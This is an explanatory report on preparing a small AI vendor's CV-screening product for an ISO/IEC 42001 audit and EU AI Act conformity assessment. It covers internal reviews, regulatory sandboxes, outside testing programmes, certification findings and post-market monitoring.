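Where the supplier offers a fixed version of the model, Firm A should use it and name it in every report. Where the supplier updates the model without notice, a test result from March may not apply to the product in June, and the saved raw outputs are the only proof of what the firm tested. Running the same small set of CVs every week would at least show that something had changed.

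Suppliers also retire old versions, so Firm A will eventually have to switch models. The European Commission warns that a substantial modification may require a new conformity assessment. The Act's definition of that term excludes changes that the provider planned for in its original assessment, and Annex IV has a place to describe them. Firm A can say there that it expects to replace the model, and list the tests it will rerun and the results it will accept. Nobody yet knows whether authorities will treat a move to a very different model as a planned change. If they don't, Firm A will have to repeat its conformity assessment, which will take weeks less if its test suite runs in an afternoon.

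## Internal review before the auditor arrives

Once Firm A's file is clear enough for an outsider to follow, the firm should arrange an internal review, in which people who did not do the work check it and its evidence. This review can catch the optimistic scores that self-assessment lets through. A fault found at this stage takes the firm a few days to fix, but any fault the certification auditor finds goes into the auditor's report.

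The usual guide to internal audits is ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), known as ISO 19011. It applies to firms of any size and covers audits done by one person. The May 2026 edition mainly adds advice on remote auditing. Following the guide is voluntary. The certification company SGS reports in *ISO 19011 Internal Auditing* (2026) that the 2018 edition uses "shall", ISO's word for a requirement, only once, in a notice about patents.

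### How a review runs

The reviewer starts by writing down the scope and the criteria. For Firm A, the scope might be the CV screener and every release of it in the past year, and the criteria might be ISO/IEC 42001 plus Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act. A reviewer with six days who tries to cover the whole company will only have time to check whether documents exist. SGS complains that many internal audits check this without establishing whether the procedures work.

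Next, the firm picks its reviewers. It needs someone who can interpret bias test results and someone who has no stake in them, and in a small firm one person rarely meets both requirements.

The reviewer then samples the evidence. The reviewer asks a developer to explain how the last change to the threshold happened and who approved it, because yes/no questions such as "Do you control changes to the threshold?" get poor answers. If the explanation raises something unexpected, the reviewer should pursue it and drop the prepared questions.

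How much to sample depends on how many records there are. Suppose the screener had 12 releases last year and two lack a test report. A random sample of four releases would miss both with a probability of (10 × 9 × 8 × 7) / (12 × 11 × 10 × 9), or about 42%. The reviewer should check all 12, since that takes perhaps an hour longer. The event logs are too long to check in full, but a sample works well if the fault is common. If 10% of entries lack the model version, 29 random entries have a 95% chance of including at least one.

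The reviewer also reruns a few important tests from the saved code and data. With a language model, the numbers won't match exactly. Firm A's bias test used 2,000 CVs of each sex and found a gap of 1 percentage point in selection rates. Suppose 1% of CVs, or about 20 for each sex, cross the shortlisting threshold between runs, with either direction equally likely. This would typically shift each selection rate by around 0.2 points and the gap by around 0.3, so a rerun should give a gap between roughly 0.4 and 1.6 points. A gap of 3 points would mean something has changed, most likely the model, the prompt or the test set.

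Each finding should state the requirement, the evidence and the difference between them: "The release procedure requires a test report before release. Release 4.1 went to customers on 3 March, but its test report is dated 9 March." If the developer disputes the finding, the reviewer records the disagreement, as ISO advises. SGS warns that an internal audit programme that never finds meaningful weaknesses may not be working.

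Management then decides which problems to fix, which to accept and whether to keep the audit date, and records its reasons. Finally, the reviewer checks the fixes. Checking that a missing document has been added takes minutes, but a revised procedure has to be used at least once before the reviewer can check it. If Firm A changes how it approves releases, the reviewer has to wait for the next release to check the change. It is therefore safer to hold the review two or three months before the audit than two or three weeks.

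### Three models for the review

ISO/IEC 42001 requires both an internal audit and a management review. According to ISMS.online, a compliance software vendor, the firm must plan an audit programme, set the scope and criteria of each audit, choose objective and impartial auditors, report the results to the relevant managers and keep records. IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* explains that the firm's management must also meet periodically to judge whether the whole system is effective.

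Neither duty is specific to AI. ISO's management-system standards share core text (ISO, 2021), so Firm A can borrow from long-standing practice in quality management (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001). The certification body NQA notes in *Internal Auditing in SMEs* that ISO's standards set no maximum interval between internal audits. A small firm chooses an interval that it can justify by the importance of each process, recent changes and earlier results.

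A token internal audit is a poor idea because the certification auditor will examine it. The ISO 9001 Auditing Practices Group (2020), whose guidance ISO publishes with the International Accreditation Forum, tells outside auditors to assess the skills applied in the internal audit, its impartiality, whether the firm planned it around risk, and how involved management was.

Annex VI of the AI Act requires much less. Firm A must complete this internal control procedure before it sells its screener under the new rules. *Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* sets out three checks. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements. It also verifies that the design and development process and the post-sale monitoring plan are consistent with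 that documentation. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark.

Annex VI does not specify who should do the checking, how many records to sample or whether to rerun any test. The developer who wrote the screener could lawfully carry out all three checks alone. Jacobs and colleagues object that Annex VI requires the assessment only once, unless the provider substantially modifies the system. Under Annex VII, a notified body keeps the quality system under surveillance. They argue that a single inspection is inconclusive for AI systems that keep learning or are hard to predict, because only time will show whether the firm follows its own procedures. They also warn that the CE mark does not protect a provider from product liability, which gives Firm A a commercial reason to do more than the minimum.

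The most demanding model is older than either. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out an internal audit for AI products that runs alongside development. Until then, outsiders had done the best-known audits of algorithms, usually after release, when the system had already affected people. Most of the paper's contributors worked at Google, and they borrowed methods from aerospace, medical devices and finance. Their framework is called SMACTR, after its five stages:

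1. Scoping: the auditors review the intended use and who it could harm, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment.
2. Mapping: they identify who built what, interview them, and start a failure modes and effects analysis, a list of the ways the product could fail and what would follow from each.
3. Artifact collection: they gather the documents that should exist, such as descriptions of the model and its data.
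4. Testing: they try to provoke the failures on the list, and rank each risk by likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the firm's stated principles, agree a repair plan with the engineers and write a report.

Raji and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional consultancy that has two clients. One wants photo booths that trigger when people smile. The audit finds that nearly 78% of the faces in the training data are of people aged 45 or under, and that the booth could exclude people who express emotion differently, including some autistic people. The consultancy can train on more varied data, make the trigger optional and go ahead. The other client wants to screen families for child abuse, where an error could separate a family or leave a child in danger, and the consultancy may cancel the project after the audit. Annex VI doesn't provide for that outcome,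 because it requires a provider to compare its product with the Act's requirements but not to ask whether the product should exist.

Standards and law have since made internal checks routine, though ISO/IEC 42001 took its audit clause from ISO's common text, not from SMACTR. The hope in the SMACTR paper that internal audits would also supply material for outside scrutiny has been less well met. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders still do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because firms carry them out in different ways and seldom share the results.

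| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Act, Annex VI | SMACTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | How the firm manages its AI work | The quality system, the documentation and their match with practice | One product, measured against the firm's principles |
| Reviewer | Objective and impartial, but may be on the staff | Anyone the provider chooses | A dedicated internal team |
| Timing | Repeated, at intervals the firm can justify | Once, then after each substantial modification | Throughout development, before launch |
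| Result | Report to management | Declaration of conformity | Report, repair plan or a decision to stop |
| Outside check | Certification auditor | None before sale | None |

Firm A has no dedicated team, but Raji and colleagues allow for a lighter version of their process. The firm can run one review that follows the structure of the ISO/IEC 42001 audit, adds the three Annex VI checks to the criteria and bases its tests on a SMACTR-style list of failures.

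### When the reviewer built the system

In a company of 20, perhaps four people understand the screener, and all four wrote parts of it. People overlook mistakes that follow from their own assumptions. Everyone at the company also wants the contract that depends on the certificate. A remedy for one of these problems may not solve the other.

The 2018 edition of ISO 19011 accepted that internal auditors in small organisations may not be fully independent of the work they audit, provided the firm makes every effort to remove bias, and ISO's 2025 draft of the new edition kept this allowance. Christensen, writing for practitioners, accepts that in a company with only a few people, the auditor may have to audit their own work. Firm A shouldn't rely on this leeway while it has other options, since ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to choose impartial auditors.

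The table compares four of those options for a review that takes six days. The day rate of 1,000 euros is an assumption.

| Remedy | Cost | Skill | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap roles with a colleague | Six staff days | High, if the colleague builds similar software | No review of own work, but the same employer and the same contract at stake |
| Board member | Little or nothing | Usually low on testing, better on decisions and records | Outside the team, but often a shareholder |
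| Hired reviewer | 6,000 euros | High, if the firm chooses well | No stake in the contract, but may want repeat business |
| Exchange with another small firm | Six staff days, plus a confidentiality agreement | High | No shared employer, but each firm may go easy on the other |

Firm A could start by having the developer of its document reader review the screener, and later having a screener developer review the document reader. The UK's Chartered IIA, a professional body for internal auditors, recommends rotating auditors between areas so that they do not grow too familiar with the people and processes they check. Firm A has only four developers, so it can't rotate them for long, but it can give part of the work to someone who has never written code. For example, an office manager can check whether approvals came before releases.

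A board member can ask the managing director awkward questions that an employee would avoid. However, few board members could judge whether a test set was good, and those who own shares gain from the sale.

Hiring a reviewer provides the most independence and costs about 0.2% of Firm A's annual revenue. The firm should not hire the consultant who wrote its policies, and it can't use its certification body, which is not allowed to certify a firm it has advised. An exchange of reviewers between firms has no fee, but the partner with the most relevant skill is likely to be a competitor. The visiting reviewer would also see job applications, so Firm A would need to remove names first or find a lawful basis for showing them.

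Firm A would probably get the best value from using both a colleague and a hired reviewer. The colleague can trace the records and rerun the tests, since wrong answers there are fairly easy to spot. For 2,000 euros, the hired reviewer can spend two days on questions that depend on judgement, such as whether a limit of 5 points was reasonable or whether the risk register leaves out a serious hazard. The hired reviewer should also pick the samples, because developers might unintentionally steer a colleague towards the tidy releases.

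Whatever form of internal review it chooses, the firm should record how the review fell short of full independence and what it did about that. Similarly, the Chartered IIA's *Small Internal Audit Functions Guidance and Tool Kit* explains that, under the 2024 Global Internal Audit Standards, a function that lacks the resources to meet a requirement should take an alternative action that achieves the same intent.

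### What each side tends to miss

Internal reviewers know where to look for problems. Raji and colleagues point out that outside investigators often reach only a system's outputs, while developers keep the training data and intermediate models as trade secrets. A certification auditor gets more access under contract, but only for a few days and mainly to existing records. If Firm A lowered the shortlisting threshold for one large customer and nobody wrote it down, the auditor would have no record to sample, but a colleague might remember the change.

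Insiders are worse than outsiders at noticing assumptions that everyone at the company shares. For example, Firm A's whole team may assume its hiring product is accurate because it agrees with experienced recruiters, although the recruiters could be biased. An outsider who has seen other hiring products is more likely to question this assumption and has less to lose by reporting the problem.

Verma and colleagues compare internal and external audits by purpose and credibility, not by how many faults each finds. Those counts would be useful but hard to compare, because a firm repairs what its own review finds before the auditor arrives. The two lists of faults will therefore hardly overlap, even if both reviewers would have spotted the same ones.

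Firm A can roughly estimate how many faults have been missed by having its colleague and its hired reviewer examine the same records separately, before any repairs. Suppose the colleague finds eight faults and the hired reviewer finds six, four of which are on both lists. The hired reviewer caught half of the colleague's eight, so the reviewer's six may be about half of a total of 12. Together they found ten, so about two faults remain unfound. The true number is probably higher, because the method assumes that all faults are equally easy to find, and some are hard for anyone to see.

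### Firm A's review

Firm A reviews the screener four weeks before its certification audit, with help from a developer who works on the document reader and a reviewer hired for two days. All but one of the 12 releases have a test report that predates them. The gap in the rerun bias test is 1.2 points, which is within the expected range. The head of support then mentions that in spring a developer lowered the threshold for one customer without approval or a test.

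The developer runs the test at that customer's threshold. The screener shortlists 800 of 2,000 men and 700 of 2,000 women, a gap of 5 points with a 95% interval of 2 to 8. The interval extends to both sides of the 5-point limit, so the result is inconclusive. The developer moves the customer back to the tested threshold the same day and looks for the cause of the gap. It also starts requiring a test and a signature for any threshold change.

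The next release is six weeks away and will be the first to follow that rule. If the audit went ahead on time, the auditor would find a new rule and no record of its use. The managing director postpones the audit by two months and tells the customer why.

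## Readiness programmes and outside help

Firm A has two months until its postponed audit and could spend some of that time getting outside help. A regulator can supervise tests in a sandbox, a specialist company can test a product, a publicly funded centre can offer equipment or advice, and an auditor can run a paid rehearsal. Some of these options take far longer than two months, and Firm A's product makes it ineligible for others.

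### How an EU sandbox works

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops or tests a product for a limited time while a regulator supervises the work and advises on the law. The idea began in 2016 with financial technology in the UK (Marcelin, *AI regulatory sandboxes*, European Parliament briefing, 2026). The AI Act requires every EU state to set up at least one sandbox for AI, alone or with other states. The July regulation moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027, and on 10 November the Commission adopted common rules for running the sandboxes.

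Any provider can apply, and the authority must reply within three months. According to newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek news report on the rules, the system must be new to the market or have changed so much that it needs a new assessment. Firm A already sells its screener, so it could enter only with a heavily revised version. Firm B's new biometric system would qualify.

Authorities then choose among the eligible applicants using criteria in the recitals (explanatory introduction) of the November rules, reproduced in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026). The criteria include how unclear the law is for the system, how much regulators would learn, the benefit to the public and the system's novelty. An authority may also consider how mature the proposal is. SMEs with an office in the EU get priority if they meet the criteria. A firm with an unusual legal problem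 therefore has a better chance than one that needs help putting its records in order, which is the more common need among small firms.

The firm and the authority agree a sandbox plan that sets the objectives, conditions, timetable and methods. Firm B's plan might allow a three-month trial in one office building with 300 volunteers, set a maximum false-match rate for each group of volunteers, and require the firm to stop if it exceeds that rate. The authority must suspend a project that creates serious and irreparable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

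SMEs take part free of charge unless the project causes exceptional costs, which the authority must warn them about in advance. Other firms, including small mid-caps, may have to pay the actual cost of the service, so a company of 300 people could be charged.

At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. The firm can also ask for written proof of the activities it completed successfully, and can use both documents in its conformity assessment. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities should take them "positively" into account, to speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent". The exit report is not an approval and creates no presumption that the system meets the Act. If Firm B had agreed its accuracy test with the authority, a notified body might accept the method and look only at the results, but it could still ask for more. The time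 saved is unknown because the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027.

Firm A would get less from an exit report. The firm assesses its own system, so no notified body would read the report, and its ISO/IEC 42001 auditor is not required to give it any weight.

Article 57(12) of the Act also protects participants from administrative fines for breaching the Act, provided they keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. If another regulator, such as a data protection authority, helped to supervise the project and gave guidance, participants are also protected from fines under the law it enforces. The July regulation did not change Article 57(12). Firm B would still have to compensate anyone harmed by its trial.

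The AI Act's sandboxes mostly leave legal requirements in place and remove the threat of a fine. Sandboxes in other fields can go further by allowing temporary exemptions from specific requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), which reports that EU states have just agreed on common principles for sandboxes in general. The principles are set out in a recommendation, and Divissenko's *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) calls the Commission's proposal for it a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

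Timing is the main obstacle for Firm B. If its national sandbox opens on the last permitted day, only four months will remain before the high-risk rules apply, and the authority could take three of them to answer the application. Firm B could apply in a country whose sandbox opens earlier, since the common rules aim for results that all states recognise. Marcelin warns that providers might use this freedom to pick the least strict sandbox.

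The Commission's AI Office may also set up an EU-level sandbox, with priority for SMEs and small mid-caps. It would cover only the systems that the AI Office supervises. These are mainly systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. A small laboratory that trains its own model and sells a product built on it could enter, but Firm A could not, because it builds on another company's model.

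### Results from sandboxes that have run

In August 2025, Spain was the only EU state with an AI sandbox in operation, according to a count that Marcelin cites. Five other states were setting one up, four had announced plans and 16 had not said what they would do.

Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service (2024) took applications to its sandbox for high-risk systems from 23 December 2024 to 23 January 2025. It received 44 and started the sandbox in April 2025 with 12 systems. Participants received training and advice on their legal duties, then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally had them checked for compliance with the Act. Eleven systems had finished by the closing event on 12 June 2026.

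The number of small participants is unclear. The ministry's *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026) mentions 18 SMEs and 6 start-ups in connection with the 44 applications, but gives no such breakdown for the 11 systems that finished. The ministry awarded diplomas but did not publish what the compliance checks found.

The sandbox also produced guidance that any firm can use. In December 2025 Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published two introductory guides, thirteen technical ones on subjects such as risk management and data governance, and a checklist tool. The guides explain the requirements using hypothetical systems, including one that recommends staff for promotion and one that records attendance by face recognition. Neither matches our two firms exactly, but Firm A could adapt the first and Firm B the second. The guides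 are not binding, and AESIA planned to update them after the July amendments. They are the only part of the Spanish programme that a firm with two months left could still use.

Regulators in Norway and the UK have run sandboxes for longer, under data protection and financial law. Their published figures show how few applicants get in:

| Sandbox | Applications | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
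| UK financial regulator, first two rounds (2016–17) | 146 | 50 | 34% |
| UK data protection regulator, first round (2019) | 64 | 10 | 16% |
| Norwegian data protection authority, first round (2021) | 25 | 4 | 16% |
| Spanish AI sandbox (2025) | 44 | 12 | 27% |

The UK financial regulator accepted 50 firms into its sandbox, and 41 went on to test. The best evidence on what happened next comes from economists at the Bank for International Settlements, who found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the sandbox, compared with firms that had not yet entered. Investors may have learned something useful about those firms, or may simply have been reassured by the regulator's name. Either way, raising more capital does not show that a firm could pass an audit. Marcelin also cites a World Bank warning that paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh a sandbox's benefits.

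### Paired testing in Singapore

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 organisations that use generative AI with 16 companies that specialise in testing it. The non-profit AI Verify Foundation (2025) ran the pilot with its parent, the Infocomm Media Development Authority. About half of the testers were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including France, Germany and the US. Recruitment took place in February 2025 and testing in March and April, and the organisers presented the lessons in May.

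Each application in the pilot had to use at least one large language model or multimodal model and be live or on its way to release. An outside tester had to examine the whole application, not just the underlying model. The pilot did not cover process compliance, which is most of what an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines. Nine applications were in full use, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and one was still in testing. Staff used 12 of the 17 applications, and in 12 a person checked the output as part of the normal workflow.

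Deployers chose which risks mattered most. Inaccurate or unreliable output led with 15 applications, followed by breaches of rules specific to the use and by unsafe content, with nine each. Unfair bias came up in five. The testers then had to turn each risk into something they could measure:

| Deployer and application | Risk | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| MIND Interview, job candidate screening | Unfair bias | Impact ratios by sex, by race, and by both together |
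| Tookitaki, anti-money-laundering assistant | Inaccuracy | Whether the right names, dates and amounts appear in its accounts |
| Standard Chartered, emails to wealthy clients | Inaccuracy and inconsistency | Rate of invented or contradictory statements; similarity of drafts from the same input |
| Changi Airport, visitor chatbot | Needless refusals | Share of refused questions that the chatbot should have answered |
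| Synapxe, health chatbot | Unsafe content | Score for how well it blocks requests that break its policy |

MIND Interview's product is the closest to Firm A's. The four-fifths rule uses the impact ratio. In its earlier result, Firm A shortlisted 480 of 2,000 women and 500 of 2,000 men, which gives a ratio of 0.96.

Testers simulated unusual situations for ten applications, wrote use-specific test data for nine, attacked seven with hostile prompts and ran standard benchmarks on five. Most of them (14) used another language model to grade the answers, and 13 used human reviewers, often to check the automated grades. At Changi General Hospital, the tester Softserve also tested the intermediate steps of an application that summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up. It compared the facts the model extracted with an expert's list, then ran those facts through the decision tree in the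 medical guideline. If the final recommendation was wrong, the hospital could see which step had failed. Firm A could do the same by checking what its document reader extracts before checking the screener's score.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that 13 of the 17 deployers had major difficulty finding suitable test data. Hospital records, for example, needed new expert annotations before an automated test could use them. Confidentiality rules denied some testers access to the data, the system's instructions or even the application itself. Ten testers had their own software platforms, which were hard to install on a deployer's network in the time available. Some applications gave different answers to the same input, and the experts who could judge the answers were in high demand.

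Deciding what to test also took up much of the schedule, so most testers ran only a few hundred cases, although two ran tens or hundreds of thousands. Firm A's own calculation showed that a few hundred CVs would be too few to test its claim about selection rates unless the tester ran each CV in a male and a female version.

Many of the pairs needed 50 to 100 hours of work between them, spread over two to four weeks, and a few needed hundreds. At the day rate of 1,000 euros assumed earlier, 50 to 100 hours would cost roughly 6,000 to 12,500 euros. Participants reported their computing costs inconsistently, but these appear to have been small.

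Few of the deployers were small developers. Most were banks, hospitals, public bodies or large companies testing tools for their own use. Only five (MIND Interview, Tookitaki, Unique, ultra mAInds and Fourtitude) built applications for business clients, as Firm A does. The Foundation doesn't give their staff numbers, so five is at best a rough upper limit on how many were small vendors of this kind.

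The pilot continued as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened on 7 July 2025 and gives builders and deployers of generative AI applications access to specialist testers for up to three months. According to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), the engagement ends with a published case study or report, and the scheme gives no regulatory approval. An application must teach the organisers something new, so a second CV screener with the same bias test might be rejected. Before applying, a small vendor should agree with its customers on what the case study may reveal.

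Participants in the pilot wanted a formal accreditation scheme for testers and cheaper access to testing. Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval, one of the testers, complained about the cost and complexity for organisations without deep expertise or large security budgets, which describes most firms of 20 people.

### Testing centres, advice hubs and subsidies

The EU co-funds testing and experimentation facilities in four sectors: healthcare, farming and food, manufacturing, and smart cities. A firm tests a nearly finished product there on realistic equipment and gets results it can add to its evidence file. SMEs usually pay a reduced price. The facilities suit a maker of crop-spraying robots much better than a maker of recruitment software, which falls outside all four sectors.

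European Digital Innovation Hubs are regional centres open to firms in any sector. They offer training, advice, small trials and help with finding finance, and public money covers much or all of the cost for SMEs. A firm typically ends up with a plan or a trained employee. Some hubs know more about the AI Act than others, so Firm A should ask whether the adviser has ever prepared a technical file.

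*Article 58*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires authorities that run AI sandboxes to direct small participants, where relevant, to these facilities and hubs and to services that help with standards documents and certification. A firm can also go to a facility or hub without entering a sandbox.

Governments can also support testing financially. In September 2025 the UK government announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to support the development of new assurance methods. A small developer would benefit only indirectly, if testing became cheaper or better. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for more direct support by allowing the government to give SMEs information, administrative help and money towards voluntary testing and certification. The Act does not fix an amount, so what a firm gets depends on each year's budget and the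 ministry's rules.

### Paid pre-audits

A pre-audit is a practice audit that any firm can buy from a consultant or a certification body. An auditor spends a day or two comparing the firm's records with the standard and lists the requirements the firm probably does not meet, known as nonconformities. The firm pays the whole cost. Problems it fixes before the certification audit do not appear in the certification report.

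A pre-audit by the certification body shows how that body interprets the standard, which is useful when the standard is new and auditors have not settled on an interpretation. But the certification audit already begins with the auditor reviewing the firm's documents and judging whether it is ready for the main visit. Firm A has also just paid an outside reviewer for two days. A pre-audit would mostly repeat that work, so it makes more sense for a firm that has had no outside review.

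The firm can't ask the pre-auditor to fix the problems they find and then certify the result. An auditor who wrote the procedure for changing Firm A's threshold would be judging their own work, and would be reluctant to find it inadequate. A certification body that sold advice would also have a reason to find problems it could charge to solve, or to hint that clients who bought its advice would pass.

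ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems, bars them from management-system consultancy, which includes writing a client's manuals or procedures and giving specific advice on how to set up its system. They may still offer general training. In a pre-audit, for example, the auditor may report that a release went to customers before its test report was signed, but may not draft a better release procedure.

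The standard has further rules for less direct links:

- Someone who has advised a firm may not take part in its certification audit for two years.
- A certification body that has carried out a firm's internal audits should normally wait two years before certifying it, and the same wait applies if a related company gave the advice.
- A certification body may not suggest that certification would be easier, faster or cheaper with a particular consultant.

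Firm A can use the last rule when it compares consultants' quotes. An accredited body is not supposed to let a partner consultant promise clients a certificate from it.

Article 31 of the AI Act similarly bars notified bodies from anything that conflicts with their independence, consultancy in particular. The November rules still encourage authorities to involve notified bodies in sandboxes, provided this doesn't compromise their tasks. A notified body could presumably watch Firm B's trial and explain which benchmarks are current. Proposing a change to the matching algorithm would be close to consultancy, and Firm B might then have to find another body for the assessment.

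Public authorities get more leeway, as the authority that guides a firm through a sandbox may later supervise the same product on the market. It earns no fee for a favourable assessment, but its staff may be reluctant to find fault with a system they helped shape.

### Whether the help improves audit results

Nobody appears to have compared the audit results of AI firms that had any of this help with those of similar firms that did not. Spain came closest, because its sandbox ended with a compliance check, but the ministry released only the number of systems that finished. In Singapore, the organisers chose not to seek access to the test results. The figures from both programmes show that firms were willing to take part and could finish, and participants' comments show what they found useful. The evidence for advice hubs and pre-audits is even weaker, usually a count of clients or a testimonial.

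Without outcome data, the best way to judge outside help is by how closely it resembles the audit. A pre-audit uses the same criteria, so it is the most likely to reduce the number of findings in a certification audit, though it may not improve the product. Paired testing is less likely to reduce findings, because Firm A could run a poor test, document it neatly and still get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. But it can reveal that a screener treats women unfairly, which matters more to applicants. Firm A has two months left and an unexplained 5-point gap at one customer's threshold, so it should spend its money on an outside bias test.

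The new EU sandboxes could produce better evidence at little cost. If half of small providers pass their first assessment without help and a sandbox raises that to three quarters, a study would need about 58 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Spain's sandbox, with 12 systems, is far too small, but 27 national sandboxes of that size would have 324 places. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, are due to evaluate the sandboxes, possibly through an independent body. They could record every applicant's first assessment result.

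Comparing accepted with rejected applicants would still be misleading, because authorities may prefer mature proposals, which would probably have done better anyway. Where several eligible applicants are equally strong, an authority could fill the last places by lottery and compare the applicants who got in with those who didn't.

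## What happens after the audit

In stage 1 of Firm A's certification audit, the auditor reviews documents, and in stage 2 the auditor samples records and interviews staff. Suppose stage 2 ends on 12 March 2027 with one finding, that one of the four changes developers have made to the screener's threshold since the firm introduced its approval rule has a test report but no signature.

### From finding to closure

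As in the internal review, the finding must name a requirement and the evidence. The ISO rules, which India's accreditation body, NABCB, reproduces in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), also forbid the auditor from suggesting a cause or a solution. Disputes that the auditor and developer can't settle go to the certification body.

A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. One missing signature out of four is probably minor. If all four were missing, the auditor would have reason to doubt that the approval rule works at all. Schellman, a certification company, warns that several minor findings against the same requirement can also add up to a major one.

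Firm A first corrects the fault. The managing director checks the test report for the unsigned change and signs it with the current date, since backdating the signature would create a false record. The firm then looks for a cause it can fix with more than a reminder to the developer. The managing director, the only person allowed to sign, was on holiday that week, and nothing stopped the developer from putting the change live without a signature. Firm A appoints a second approver and makes its release script reject any threshold change that lacks an approval. As proof, it keeps the signed records of the next two changes and the log of a deliberate attempt to release a change without approval, which the script blocked.

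Schellman wants a completed nonconformity report within 14 days; other certifiers set their own limits. The certification body can issue the certificate once it has accepted the firm's plan to fix any minor findings and verified the fixes for any major ones. If it can't verify a major fix within six months of the last day of stage 2 (by 12 September in this case), it must repeat stage 2.

Six months is enough for a firm that releases software every month, but a firm with two releases a year might have no chance to use its new procedure before the deadline. Stretching out the audit does not solve this, because European Accreditation's *Question 36.14 Corrections and corrective actions* (2018) advises that an audit with a nine-month gap in the middle of stage 2 could hardly take less time than a new one.

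### Surveillance, renewal and expiry

Someone other than the auditor decides whether to certify Firm A. If Firm A is certified on 9 April 2027, its first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months and another in the next calendar year, and it must renew the certificate before it expires in April 2030. A surveillance audit is smaller than the initial audit, but it always covers internal audits, management review, complaints, changes and fixes for earlier findings, so the auditor will ask about the signatures again. If the new approver has also been ignoring the rule, the same fault could become a major finding.

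At renewal, the certification body must verify that the firm has fixed any major finding before the certificate expires. If the certificate expires first, the firm has six months to finish the outstanding work before it needs at least a new stage 2 audit, according to European Accreditation's *EN ISO/IEC 17021-1*. The restored certificate's expiry date is based on the old cycle, so the lapse shortens its term.

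Firm B faces a different cycle if it needs a notified body. The European Commission's *Annex VII* provides for "periodic" audits but sets no interval, and the notified body may run extra tests on the product during them. The July regulation extended this surveillance of the quality system to AI in regulated products. Certificates last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for regulated products, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 44 Certificates*.

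| | Firm A: ISO/IEC 42001 | Firm A: AI Act, internal control | Firm B: AI Act, notified body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found before approval | Major: verified repair. Minor: accepted plan | The firm repairs them before it signs the declaration | Refusal with detailed reasons, then a new application |
| Later checks | Yearly audit | The firm's own monitoring; an authority may inspect | Periodic audits, possibly with tests |
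| Lifetime | Three years | No expiry date | Up to four years |
| Change to the product | Auditor reviews it at the next audit | New self-assessment if the change is substantial | Firm tells the notified body before making the change |

If the notified body refuses Firm B a certificate because of its training data, Firm B must retrain the system before it can apply again.

### The monitoring plan

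No auditor visits Firm A under the AI Act, so most of the surveillance depends on its post-market monitoring plan. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life, and the plan is part of the technical documentation. The official template for the plan, due by 2 September 2027, may come only three months before the rules apply to Annex III systems.

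Firm A can write most of the plan without the template. The plan should include the weekly rerun of a fixed set of CVs, the count of recruiters' overrides, and a quarterly comparison of selection rates at each customer. Each check needs a limit and a named person who acts when a result crosses it. The quarterly check depends on customers' data, so Firm A's contracts should require customers to supply it.

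If a provider has reason to think, for example from monitoring, that its high-risk system breaches the Act, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately and to tell the customers concerned. This duty applies even if a certification auditor has accepted a repair plan for a minor finding.

### When the audited version disappears

Yearly checks and multi-year certificates suit products that change slowly. Firm A's supplier may replace its language model twice a year, and once the old version is retired, nobody can rerun the audited product. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate remains valid after such a change because it covers how Firm A manages changes, whichever model it uses. The EU assessment covers a particular system, so a large enough change makes it out of date.

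Under the AI Act, a substantial modification is a change made after the product goes on sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in its first conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Recital 128 is looser, covering any change that "may affect" compliance and giving a new operating system as an example. Read literally, it would cover a great many updates.

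*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), discusses a case very close to Firm A's. A vendor replaces the general-purpose model under a hiring tool with a newer one, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Whether this change counts as substantial depends largely on whether the vendor anticipated it in the first assessment. The Act's separate exception for systems that keep learning after sale probably won't help Firm A, whose screener does not adapt itself in use.

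So a provider has a reason to list a broad range of expected changes in its documentation. But a plan that allowed for any language model would be less convincing, because Firm A could not have assessed the risks of them all.

The Commission planned guidelines on substantial modification for 2026, but they were still pending when CERRE wrote in June. CERRE wants them to keep routine updates outside the regime, possibly with a periodic check on whether many small updates have added up to a large one. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that gave its series support or input, and they would gain from a lenient rule. The periodic check would make the rule stricter, and there is a good argument for it. If a system starts with a 1-point gap between men and women and each of four updates adds 1 point, no update looks alarming compared with the version before it, but the gap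 grows to 5 points.

### How Firm A handles an update

Suppose the supplier announces in April 2028 that it will retire Firm A's model in 90 days. Suppose also that Firm A's plan provides for a change of model and that the firm has already done its first EU assessment. If it hadn't, the switch itself could bring the screener under the Act.

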